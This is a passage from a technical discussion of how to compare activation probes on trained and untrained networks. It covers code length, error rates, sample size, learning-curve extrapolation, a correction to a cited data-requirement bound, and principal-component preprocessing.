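Voita and Titov say that such differences are much clearer in code length than in accuracy. That is true of the raw percentages, but the results are more mixed for error rates. On parts of speech, the random copy made almost twice as many errors and needed about 1.5 times as many bits. On phrases, it made about 1.6 times as many errors and needed 1.9 times as many bits. For parts of speech, comparing errors instead of accuracy could thus have provided much of what code length adds.

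Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is necessary for large datasets, since ordinary probes already separate trained from random networks once repeated items are removed. They add that, in a standard approximation, the length of the probe's own description depends on its number of parameters and on N, so it is the same for both networks. But the total length also depends on how well the probe fits the labels, which differs between the networks. Removing repeats is the more direct test when repetition is the suspected problem. With a few hundred labels and no repeats, there is nothing to filter out, and a learning curve or its code length is still useful.

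Code length also depends on N. Whitney and colleagues computed it for ELMo's three layers on the same tagging task. The word embeddings had the shortest code with 461 examples and the longest with about 475,000. They therefore recommend choosing a target loss first and reporting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while the embeddings did not reach that loss.

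This measure has the advantage that it can be reported as "more than N" when N labels are too few to reach the target accuracy. In the worked example, with 100 labels and a target of 80%, the compact representation needs about 39 examples and the diffuse one needs more than 100. That lower bound is correct and does not suggest that the diffuse representation lacks the property.

### When no more labels are available

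Collecting more labels is often impossible, particularly for rare behaviour such as deception, but the researcher can still sweep downwards by training on halves and quarters of the existing data. If the baseline is still improving at the largest sample size and the real features have levelled off, the gap will probably shrink with more data. Whether or not the baseline is still improving, the report should describe the gap as a difference in ease of learning and state the sample size, as in "With 400 labelled statements, the probe reached 85% on the trained network and 70% on the untrained one."

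Extrapolating the curves beyond the data is unreliable. In the diffuse representation, accuracy rises by about 1.5 points per doubling between N = 25 and N = 100. Extending that trend in a straight line on the log scale gives 66% at N = 10,000, but the true value is 80%.

Knowing the right formula hardly helps in estimating the ceiling from accuracies measured at small N. If Φ(z) is the accuracy, then $1/z^2=1+4096/N$ in the diffuse representation, and the constant 1 determines the ceiling. At N = 100, $1/z^2$ is about 42, but with 1,000 test items the error in the measured accuracy puts it anywhere from 18 to 171, so no fit could recover the constant from such data.

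A researcher who extrapolates the curve should first test the method by fitting it without the largest values of N and checking its predictions there. Wu and Wei report a similar test that extrapolates across model sizes rather than training-set sizes. Laws fitted to smaller models predicted the probe error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The fits used up to a million labels.

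*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites earlier findings that learning curves level off in ways that depend on the task, and that probes that no longer benefit from more data may still benefit from new kinds of data. A plateau may therefore mean only that the added examples are too similar to the earlier ones.

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show how to estimate from a pilot study how many training examples are needed to compare two probes. They take half the gap between the probes' accuracies and use a theoretical bound to find the number of examples at which each probe's accuracy should be within that distance of its best possible value. For a gap of ten points and 4,096 coordinates, this gives about 40,000 training examples.

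The calculation appears to contain a mistake. The bound depends on the number of different probes that the weights can express, which the paper gives as $2^{32}\times 4{,}097$ for 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each. The correct number is $(2^{32})^{4097}$, for which the same bound would require more than 70 million examples. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the recommended sizes were enough to detect the differences with a probability above 0.8, so their rule may work as a rough guide, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

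Reducing capacity on both sides of a small-sample comparison can make it fairer if the reduction keeps the signal. Unlabelled activations can help even when labels are scarce, since they require only a forward pass. In the diffuse representation, the difference between the classes makes the variance along μ twice as large as in any other direction. With 100,000 unlabelled examples, the first principal component would lie close to μ. A probe on the first 16 components, trained on 100 labels, would then reach about 81%, compared with 82% for the compact representation. With fewer than about 4,096 unlabelled examples, the components would be nearly useless.

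With real activations, restricting the probes to a few components can lower accuracy for both feature sets. In that case, a stronger penalty on all the coordinates is the safer way to limit the two probes.
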